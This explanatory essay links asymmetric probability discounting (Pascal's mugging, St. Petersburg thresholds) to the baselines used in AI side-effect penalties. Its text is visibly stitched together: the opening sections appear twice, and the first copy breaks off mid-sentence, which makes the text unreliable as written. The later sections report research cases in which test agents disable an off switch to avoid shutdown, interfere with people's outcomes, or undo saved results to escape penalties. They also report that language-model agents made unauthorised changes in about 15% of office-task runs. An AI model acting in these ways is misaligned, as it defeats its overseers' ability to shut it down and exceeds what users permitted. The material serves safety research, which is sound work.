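# Inaction and default outcomes as the zero point when improbable gains are ignored and improbable catastrophes are not

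## Why does ignoring improbable gains but not improbable catastrophes require a zero point?

Probability discounting is the view that an agent, human or artificial, should treat very small probabilities as zero when it chooses. Philosophers proposed it because, under the standard theory of rational choice, a large enough promised gain can outweigh every ordinary consideration, however unlikely the gain is. Asymmetric probability discounting ignores very improbable gains but gives very improbable losses their full weight. It therefore needs a zero point, an outcome against which others count as gains or losses, and changing the zero point can reverse its advice. Natural candidates are the world as it was before the agent chose and the world as it would be if the agent did nothing. Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems have tried both for a different purpose, calling them baselines.

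### Promises too large to refuse

Under the standard theory, an agent should maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good the agent considers an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. A ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of 50 units of utility, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so the agent should give up 4 units for it but not 6. The calculation sets no limit on how small the probability or how large the prize can be.

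Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, wrote a dialogue about what this permits. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal, a committed maximiser, a business deal instead. The first offers fail, because Pascal lowers his estimate as the sums rise: he allows perhaps 1 chance in 1,000 of getting back ten times his money, and far less for 2,000 times. The mugger then claims magical powers to grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. That is an expected 100 days for the price of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Had he named a smaller probability, a bigger promise would have done the job. (In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, which the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes,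 the mugger makes a threat.)

Nicolaus Bernoulli met a similar difficulty in 1713. In the St. Petersburg game, a simplified form of his puzzle, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected winnings. Since there are infinitely many possible lengths, the expected winnings are infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) recounts his remedy, which was that cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

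The naturalist Buffon set the threshold for negligible probabilities at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, which reasonable people ignore. With that threshold, only the first thirteen flips matter and the St. Petersburg game is worth about 13 dollars. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's risk of dying within 24 hours. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, holds that a rational agent may ignore small probabilities but need not, and that the threshold can differ between situations. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, holds that a rational agent must ignore them, "regardless of the utilities" at stake, but lets each person set a threshold within reason. His own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats fifty tails in a row as negligible.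 Pascal could refuse the mugger under Buffon's, Condorcet's or Monton's threshold.

### Why make an exception for catastrophes?

The thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred billion, and there are problems at both ends of the range. A very low threshold leaves most of the original problem unsolved. Kosonen points out that, for any sure good, an agent with Monton's threshold and unbounded utilities still prefers a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of some finite prize. A very low threshold also gives no protection against a swindler whom the agent gives a one-in-a-million chance of telling the truth.

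A high threshold does protect, but if it applies to everything then the agent stops looking at rare disasters as well. An operator who disregards whatever is less likely than 1 in 1,000 will spend nothing to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, meets this objection while proposing that AI agents discard outcomes below a cutoff. Razdan ties the cutoff to the chance that the agent's own reasoning has failed, which might be 1 in 10 billion or less, and replies that most catastrophic risks are far likelier than that. For the rest, specialised safety analyses can work with different thresholds. I doubt

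## Why does ignoring improbable gains but not improbable catastrophes require a zero point?

Probability discounting is the view that an agent, human or artificial, should treat very small probabilities as zero. Philosophers proposed it because, under the standard theory of rational choice, a large enough promised gain can outweigh every ordinary consideration, however unlikely it is. Asymmetric probability discounting ignores very improbable gains but gives very improbable losses their full weight. It therefore needs a zero point, an outcome against which others count as gains or losses, and changing the zero point can reverse which option the rule favors. Natural candidates are the world as it was before the agent chose and the world as it would be if the agent did nothing. Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems have tried both for a different purpose, calling them baselines.

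### Promises too large to refuse

Under the standard theory, an agent should maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of 50 units of utility, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so it is worth giving up 4 units for it but not 6. The calculation sets no limit on how small the probability or how large the prize can be.

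Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, wrote a dialogue about what this permits. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal, a committed maximiser, a business deal instead. The first offers fail, because Pascal lowers his estimate as the sums rise: he allows perhaps 1 chance in 1,000 of getting back ten times his money, and far less for 2,000 times. The mugger then claims magical powers to grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. That is an expected 100 days for the price of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Had he named a smaller probability, a bigger promise would have done the job. (In Eliezer Yudkowsky's original version, which the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes,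 the mugger makes a threat.)

Nicolaus Bernoulli met a similar difficulty in 1713. In the simplified form of his puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each of the infinitely many possible game lengths adds one dollar to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay 20 coins to play. Kosonen (2022) recounts his solution in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*: cases of very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

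The naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Only the first thirteen flips of the St. Petersburg game then matter, and the game is worth about 13 dollars. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's risk of dying within 24 hours. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, holds that a rational agent may ignore small probabilities but need not, and that the threshold can differ between situations. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, requires agents to ignore them, "regardless of the utilities" at stake. He lets each person set a threshold within reason, and his own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats fifty tails in a row as negligible. The thresholds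 of Buffon, Condorcet and Monton would all allow Pascal to refuse the mugger.

### Why make an exception for catastrophes?

A very low threshold leaves most of the problem unsolved. Kosonen points out that an agent with Monton's threshold and unbounded utilities still prefers a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance of a finite prize to any sure good, if the prize is large enough. Such a threshold also doesn't protect against a swindler plausible enough to be given a one-in-a-million chance of telling the truth.

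A high threshold protects an agent from million-to-one offers, but if it applies to everything, the agent also ignores rare disasters. An operator who disregards anything less likely than 1 in 1,000 will spend nothing to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that AI agents discard outcomes below a cutoff tied to the chance that the agent's own reasoning has failed, which might be 1 in 10 billion or less. Razdan answers the objection about rare disasters by noting that most catastrophic risks are far likelier than that. Separate safety analyses can use other thresholds for risks that are both grave and very unlikely. But with a cutoff that low, the agent must consider million-to-one offers again, and giving disasters their own threshold is already a kind of asymmetry.

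Kosonen gives a starker example, with a threshold of 0.02. One option gives a 0.98 chance of $1 and otherwise nothing. The other gives a 0.99 chance of $1 and a 0.01 chance of losing $1,000,000. An agent who ignores small probabilities of both gains and losses takes the second option for an extra 0.01 chance of a dollar, and would do so however large the loss. An agent who ignores only improbable gains values the second option at about −$9,999 and takes the first. But if the gains and losses are swapped, this agent will pass up a 0.01 chance of winning a million dollars to avoid a 0.01 increase in the chance of losing a dollar, which is also strange, though not ruinous.

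Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes another case, from the philosopher Richard Chappell. An asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people could each fire a moderately expensive missile with a 1-in-a-billion chance of knocking it off course. If the missiles hit or miss independently, firing all of them has about a 63% chance of success. But if everyone ignores probabilities under 1 in 100 million, nobody fires. Counting improbable catastrophes gives each person a reason to fire only if the impact is treated as a loss that not firing would bring about. If the impact is instead treated as the default outcome, each missile offers a very improbable gain, and an agent who counts improbable catastrophes but not improbable gains ignores it.

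The best-known philosophical precedent for weighting threats above promises is Hans Jonas's ethics of technology. Bertrand Guillaume's *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) traces what Jonas called the heuristics of fear, the principle that where forecasts disagree, we ought "to give ear to those that warn catastrophe". Jonas's reasons are that modern technology has effects nobody can fully predict, that many of them are irreversible, and that humanity's survival is among the things at stake. People can carry on much as before after missing a fortune, but not after extinction. This supports treating some losses differently from gains, but it doesn't justify counting every improbable loss, such as a lost wallet. Jonas's principle is also about choosing between rival forecasts rather than setting a probability threshold.

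Positive and negative fanaticism are at least logically separable, and Kosonen defines them separately. Positive fanaticism holds that a tiny probability of a large enough good is better than any sure good, and negative fanaticism holds that a tiny probability of a large enough evil is worse than any sure evil. Someone who ignores improbable gains but not improbable catastrophes rejects the first and accepts the second. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* also gives separate "negative" versions of its categories for bad payoffs.

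The arguments about gains and losses run in parallel, which is a problem for the asymmetry. Suppose, in a case Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, that you have a year to live and the devil offers you ten happy years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades you have about 2 chances in 10²² of an unimaginably long life, and you die shortly afterwards. An agent that ignores gains with a probability below 1 in 1,000 refuses the 6,905th trade, having accepted the 6,904th on the same terms. When losses replace the rewards, the asymmetric agent accepts the reasoning at every step. Anyone who defends the asymmetry needs to explain why the steps are compelling only for losses.

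Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, remark that loss aversion may explain people's intuitions about the mugging, but that it may not be rational. If so, it doesn't justify the asymmetry. Rethink Priorities' own defence of ignoring small probabilities applies equally to losses and gains. The reason is that our evidence is usually too coarse to tell one minute probability from another, so we may sometimes round such guesses to zero. Chappell similarly separates the asteroid, where the small chances come from a known model, from the mugger, where the small number only expresses disbelief. On that view, an agent should distinguish known chances from guesses, and treating gains and losses differently only roughly approximates that distinction. The approximation is still usable for an agent that needs a high probability threshold to refuse absurd promises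 but must also keep guarding against unlikely accidents.

### Adding up gains and losses

To apply the asymmetry, the agent must first sort outcomes into gains and losses. Kosonen describes a version of discounting, baseline stochastic discounting, that already does the sorting, although it then treats both sides alike. The agent starts from a baseline or status quo prospect, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. It works out how much better or worse than the baseline each possible outcome of an option would be. Then it lines up the gains from smallest to largest, g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, and adds them level by level:

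g₁ × P(gain of at least g₁) + (g₂ − g₁) × P(gain of at least g₂) + (g₃ − g₂) × P(gain of at least g₃) + …

The agent stops before the first level whose probability is below the threshold. It does the same with the losses, from the smallest to the largest, and subtracts the result. This calculation differs from expected utility only because the agent stops early. As a result, the agent treats an enormous, improbable gain as if it were no bigger than the largest gain it has at least the threshold probability of reaching.

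Take a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and an option with these possible results:

| Change from the baseline | Probability |
|---|---|
| +1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| +100 | 0.01 |
| +10 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.3898 |
| −5 | 0.4 |
| −200,000 | 0.0001 |

The chance of gaining at least 10 is 0.2101, which contributes 2.101. The chance of gaining at least 100 is 0.0101, and the extra 90 contributes 0.909. The chance of gaining a million is below the threshold, so the agent ignores it and the gains total 3.01. The chance of losing at least 5 is 0.4001, which contributes a loss of about 2, and the agent counts no larger losses. The option is therefore worth about +1, whereas ordinary expected utility would give +81.

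If the threshold applies only to gains, the loss of 200,000 counts again and accounts for 20 of the 22 in total losses, so the option is worth about −19. This is the cumulative rule, under which the agent ignores a level of gain only if the chance of gaining at least that much is below the threshold, but counts every loss at its full probability. Kosonen does not propose this rule, but removing the threshold for losses from Kosonen's version produces it.

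The state rule is a cruder alternative to the cumulative rule. It applies to states of the world, the different ways things might turn out. The agent ignores every state whose probability is below the threshold, unless its outcome is below zero. The two rules give the same result for a single improbable jackpot, but they differ when a decent chance of gain is made up of many small chances. For example, a raffle might have twenty different prizes, worth 10,001, 10,002 and so on up to 10,020, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. The raffle is worth about 100 under the cumulative rule, since the chance of winning at least 10,001 is 1 in 100. But it is worth nothing under the state rule, since the probability of each winning state is below the threshold.

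The state rule also shares a defect that Kosonen finds in the symmetric version. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100. Option A pays $10 on 1 to 50 and $100 on 51. Option B is identical except that it pays $100 on 50, so it is never worse than A and is better on that number. But with a threshold of 0.03, an agent who ignores improbable states prefers A, because B's $100 state has a probability of only 0.02 and the agent therefore ignores what B pays on 50. Under the cumulative rule A and B tie, and comparing their full expected utilities can break the tie in B's favour. This makes the cumulative rule the better candidate, though the state rule is often easier to use in calculations.

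### One offer, two zeros

Someone asks the agent to pay 10 for a 1-in-a-million chance of receiving 1,000,000,000. The agent's threshold for ignoring improbable gains is 1 in 1,000. A plain expected-value maximiser would pay, because the chance is worth 1,000 and costs 10.

Suppose the zero point is the outcome of refusing to pay. Paying then means an almost certain loss of 10 and a very improbable gain of 999,999,990. The agent ignores the gain, values paying at about −10, and refuses, however large the other party makes the prize.

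Suppose instead that the zero point is the outcome of paying, which varies by state. If the promise is genuine, the agent has its fortune, and if not, it is 10 poorer. Relative to this zero point, refusing leaves the agent 10 better off in nearly every state and 999,999,990 worse off in one state in a million. That shortfall is now a loss, so it counts in full despite being improbable.

| Zero | Option | Promise good (1 in 1,000,000) | Promise empty | Value to the agent |
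|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Pay | +999,999,990, ignored | −10 | about −10 |
| Refusing | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Having paid | Pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Having paid | Refuse | −999,999,990, in full | +10 | −990 |

Not paying saves 10, but the improbable loss weighs about −1,000, so the total is about −990 and the agent pays. Both the cumulative rule and the state rule give this result, even though the money and the odds have not changed.

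In general, let the price be c, the prize G and its probability p. If the zero point is having paid, refusing is worth c − pG, so the agent pays whenever pG is greater than c. An expected utility maximiser pays under the same condition, so moving the zero point has removed all protection against Pascal's mugging.

Moving the zero doesn't affect an expected utility maximiser's choices, because it changes the expected utility of every option by the same amount. Symmetric discounters are also safe in this example, since from the second zero they ignore the improbable loss and keep their 10. But the zero can change their preferences in other cases. In Kosonen's choice between the two gambles on a dollar, the agent prefers the one with the possible million-dollar loss when it measures from having nothing. If it already holds that gamble and measures from there, swapping it for the safer one brings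 a 0.01 chance of being a million better off and a 0.01 chance of being a dollar worse off. The agent ignores both, uses expected utility to break the tie, and prefers the safer gamble. The asymmetry makes this dependence on the zero much easier to exploit, because an item that crosses the zero goes from no weight to full weight.

Whoever can move the zero point can easily turn a gain that the agent ignores into an averted loss that it must count. This is the redescription problem. For example, the other party might write that it has already entered the agent for the payout and charged it 10, and that the agent may cancel for a refund. Letting the entry stand is equivalent to paying, and cancelling to refusing, with the same outcomes at the same odds. But an agent that takes the existing arrangement as its zero point will treat cancelling as an improbable but huge loss, which it must count.

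The term "status quo" is too vague to fix the zero point. Kosonen at one point equates the baseline with doing nothing, and elsewhere considers the gamble the agent already holds. These could differ when someone has just signed the agent up to a gamble, since doing nothing could mean either leaving the arrangement alone or never having entered it. An asymmetric rule therefore needs a zero point fixed by something that the party offering the gamble cannot redescribe. This rules out the wording of the offer, a default that party wrote, and a hope raised by its promise. The state of the world before the offer, and what would follow if the agent did nothing, seem at first to be harder to redescribe.

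## What baselines do AI impact measures use, and what goes wrong with them?

Since at least 2016, researchers have used both inaction and default outcomes as baselines to try to keep AI agents from damaging things their designers forgot to mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way, and since the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

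Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalising change to the environment in general. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random disruption is more likely to be bad than good. To penalise change, the designer has to say what counts as no change, and this is the job of the baseline. In the usual form of the proposal, the agent receives at each step t

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

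Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the next state, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The function d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β is the penalty's weight.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019) explain the penalty weight β with a vase and an omelette. Walking through a vase saves the agent a little time, while making an omelette requires breaking eggs. For illustration, suppose the shortcut is worth 1 unit of reward, the omelette is worth 50, and each breakage is a deviation of 0.1. With β at 100, the penalty for either breakage is 10 units, so the agent walks round the vase but still breaks the eggs.

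*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the same structure but puts an upper bound on the task reward and none on the penalty. This precaution is relevant to Pascal's mugger because, without it, a large enough reward could always outweigh the penalty for a large impact.

### Three worlds to compare with

The literature has mainly considered three baselines. In the formulas below, the number in brackets is the step from which the agent does nothing.

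| Baseline | Formula | Baseline state at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world as it was when the agent started |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since it started |
| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action |

Suppose a vase on a moving conveyor belt will fall off the end and break at step 5. The agent lifts it off at step 3 and then stands still. At step 10, the initial-state baseline is an intact vase on the belt. The inaction baseline is a broken vase, because the vase would have fallen if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline is an intact vase beside the belt, because the agent had already moved it before its latest action.

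Amodei and colleagues reject the initial state as a baseline because an agent using it would resist every other source of change, including natural processes and other people's actions. They suggest instead comparing the agent's results with those of a very passive policy, such as a robot standing still.

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never turns on. They want this to be a real possibility, so they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the probabilities of various facts about the world when the signal arrives with their probabilities when it does not. Later researchers mostly replaced the AI that never starts with one that repeats a null action, which simplifies the calculation.

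Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They also point out that each baseline assumes something different about what people have already arranged to their liking. The initial state baseline assumes they have arranged the state of the world at the start. The inaction baseline assumes they have arranged the processes under way at the start, such as a belt carrying food to a customer. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that people go on adjusting those processes in response to what the agent does.

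None of these baselines is meant to be a good outcome. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that doing nothing can end badly. But the agent doesn't cause those bad outcomes, so they are not side effects of its actions, and the baseline serves to filter them out. Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), gave much the same answer to a reader of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* who had noticed that the baseline is sometimes what ought to happen and sometimes a pedestrian's death. Krakovna replied that the baseline shows only what happens by default, and that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each new environment. An agent can therefore measure its impact correctly against a baseline in which something terrible happens.

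### How far from the baseline?

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, this is just the best available chance of ever getting to y. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). Its flaw is that it reaches its maximum as soon as the way back is closed. A robot that has broken one vase can then break a hundred more at no extra cost.

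Relative reachability fixes this by looking at all the states the agent could have reached from the baseline:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. A world with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. If the agent can break vases but not mend them, and γ is 1, it can reach all four states while both vases are intact. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the states, so the deviation is 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

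Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of goals. For each goal, or auxiliary reward function, the agent works out how well it could do from the actual state and from the baseline, and the penalty is the average size of the difference:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|𝓡|) × Σ |V_r(s′ₜ) − V_r(sₜ)|

Here 𝓡 is the set of auxiliary reward functions and V_r is the most reward the agent could collect under function r. Breaking a vase makes the agent worse at every goal that involves the vase. The set needn't include the designer's real goal. Turner and colleagues generated their reward functions at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their tests.

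Relative reachability counts only decreases in what the agent can do, while attainable utility also counts increases. One of Turner and colleagues' tests shows why they counted both. The agent would be shut down unless it disabled an off switch, and agents that counted only decreases disabled it, because staying on did not reduce what they could do. Counting only decreases looks a little like asymmetric discounting, but it applies to the agent's abilities, not to how good the outcome is. Attainable utility has a related weakness, because it can penalise improvements. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI running a chemical plant that finds a costless way to capture carbon dioxide. People would want it to capture the gas, but a penalty on impact would discourage it.

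### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. They used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each state and improves it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour, and 0 means the failure that the gridworld was designed to test for. The agent had no access to this score, but the researchers used it to choose the best of eight values of β for each penalty, so bad tuning is unlikely to explain the failures.

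In the first world, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt, so it has no reason to touch the sushi. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8.

Relative reachability and attainable utility both lowered the score to 0 when the baseline was the initial state. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state in which the sushi exists. That counts as a loss compared with the initial state, so the agent prevents it by taking the sushi away from the person. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With the two inaction baselines, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the agent has no loss to prevent, and every penalty scored close to 1.

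Unreachability also passed with the initial state baseline, but only because the agent could never return to the exact starting state. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

The second world has a vase on the belt instead of the sushi, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off before it breaks. The episode lasts 20 steps. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, most of the penalties led to offsetting, in which the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

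The agent puts the vase back because it gets the reward only once, while the penalty recurs. Suppose the vase would break at step 5 and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each later step with the vase intact. An agent that saves the vase and leaves it alone loses about 15 by the end of the episode. An agent that saves the vase and then puts it back soon stops being penalized and keeps its reward of 50.

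| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Interference with relative reachability and attainable utility | No offsetting |
| Inaction | No interference | Offsetting with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting |

A few combinations with the inaction baseline did avoid offsetting. Relative reachability avoided it when γ was 1 and only decreases counted. An agent that saves a vase can still break it later, so with no discount for delay, saving the vase removes no options and creates no penalty to offset. Unreachability avoided offsetting with γ at 1 for the same reason. Attainable utility avoided it some of the time when only decreases counted, which the researchers attributed to the learning process not having settled.

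Stepwise inaction avoided both failures with every measure. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, at the step when it also earns the reward, and from then on the baseline includes the saved vase. In another test world, where the agent had to push a box out of its way without wedging it into a corner, the unreachability measure failed with every baseline. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the best choices were relative reachability or attainable utility with stepwise inaction, and undiscounted relative reachability with plain inaction.

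Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with agents that planned nine steps ahead and used 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent with the initial-state baseline stopped a pallet from reaching a person, and the one with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. The agent with the stepwise inaction baseline passed all five tests. These results are only partly independent confirmation because the vase test came from an earlier version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper.

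Both groups built each world to bring out a particular failure, so the results can't show how often an agent would interfere or offset in ordinary use. But they do show that the designer's choice of baseline alone can lead an agent to do either, even when no one rewards it for doing so.

### Interference, defined

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) defined interference formally. Their definition removes the task reward, leaving only the extra reward for avoiding side effects. If some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. With no task to do, any departure from the baseline must serve some other purpose.

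The paper also proposes an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Breaking a vase lowers this reward, because nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. Without a baseline, an agent with this reward interfered in the sushi restaurant in every episode, since a future task might involve the sushi.

Krakovna and colleagues added a baseline, an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents set out towards the goal of a future task, and the reward depends on whichever arrives later. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the reward is γ to the power of the larger number. This can never exceed γ to the power N′, which is what an agent gets by doing nothing. So in a world without chance events, no policy can beat doing nothing, and the incentive to interfere disappears. In the sushi restaurant, interference fell from once per episode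 to never. When a neural network estimated the reward, it fell from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05.

Chance events complicate inaction baselines. Suppose a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent shouldn't interfere if the person is going to knock it over, and otherwise it shouldn't break the vase itself. Comparing the world with an average over both cases doesn't give the right answer in either, so the agent needs to know what would have happened by default in the case it is in. In a simulation, the researcher can rerun the same chance events with the agent doing nothing, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside simulations. Any zero point that varies with the state of the world has the same problem.

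### Harm that arrives late

Stepwise inaction has its own problem with delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is in the air, while in the baseline it is still in the agent's hand, so the difference is small. By the time the vase hits the ground a few steps later, it would have broken whether or not the agent acted at the latest step. The broken vase is therefore in the baseline too, and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

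Turner and colleagues, and later Krakovna and colleagues, solve this with inaction rollouts. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it did nothing from now on, and it compares the prediction from the actual state with the prediction from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first prediction, where it is already falling, but stays in the agent's hand in the second, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it lets go.

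Turner and colleagues compare the predictions at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) combine the comparisons at all later steps, giving the one k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ.

A rollout can greatly change the penalty. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1 unit, because the agent compares this with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch. With a rollout, the agent compares it with being shut down, and the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 units at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments.

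Rollouts also lead to penalties for some harmless actions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent does nothing after leaving the ground, so it can't prepare to land, and the penalty includes a bad landing that the agent would have avoided. They suggest predicting what the agent would do next instead of assuming that it does nothing.

### The opened door

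By 2020 most researchers working on impact measures considered stepwise inaction with rollouts the best baseline, because it avoided both interference and offsetting. Krakovna then showed, in the LessWrong post and the paper on future tasks, that avoiding all offsetting is also a problem.

In the main example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent receives a penalty. Closing the door behind it would save the vase but does not reduce that penalty, because from the next step on, the baseline includes the open door and the vase that is about to fall.

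Suppose the penalty for the broken vase is 5 and the effort of closing the door counts as 1. With stepwise inaction, the agent loses 5 if it leaves the door open and 6 if it closes it. Closing it may lose the agent 11 if the deviation measure counts a saved vase as a change from a default in which the vase breaks. In the plain inaction baseline, the door never opened and the vase is intact. The agent then loses 5 for leaving the door open and only 1 for closing it, so it closes the door.

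In Krakovna's other example, an agent accelerates a car towards its destination. By default, the car then keeps rolling towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The impact measure penalizes the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so braking counts as a deviation.

Closing the door, braking, and putting the vase back on the belt all undo effects of the agent's own actions. The vase case differs because the effect being undone was the point of the task. The designer wanted the vase off the belt, whereas nobody wanted the door open for its own sake. A baseline contains no information about the task's purpose, so stepwise inaction removes every reason to offset, good or bad, and plain inaction leaves them all in place.

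Vika proposed going back to the plain inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent earns its reward for every step in which the vase is intact, rather than once for taking it off the belt, it no longer benefits from putting the vase back. Where that isn't feasible, the designer could restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. The saved vase would become part of the new baseline, but the open door would still count as a change because opening it earned no reward.

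Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to the change to the task reward. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough for the agent to ignore the side effects of staying in the rewarded state. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done also has a new reason to avoid being switched off, which seems to me the most serious objection. They called offsetting an unsolved problem. They suggested using a causal model of the task, so that the agent may undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal, but they had no general version for tasks without a single goal.

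Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the harm from undoing an action depends on when the agent undoes it. Closing a door a minute after opening it is unlikely to upset anyone, but reversing something the agent did years ago could do serious harm, because other people will have made plans around the change. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares its plan with doing nothing over that period. The agent could then offset recent effects but would leave older ones alone. The penalty would still not cover harm that arrives after the period ends.

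### From baselines to permissions

These older experiments used far simpler agents than today's, but some of the method is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents, scoring each proposed action by how much several overseers' ratings of it differ from their ratings of a cautious default, such as deferring or doing nothing.

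Most recent work on the side effects of language-model agents compares an agent's changes with what the user authorised, rather than with a counterfactual world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has permitted, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also posts a comment on the internal ticket about it. The agent made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

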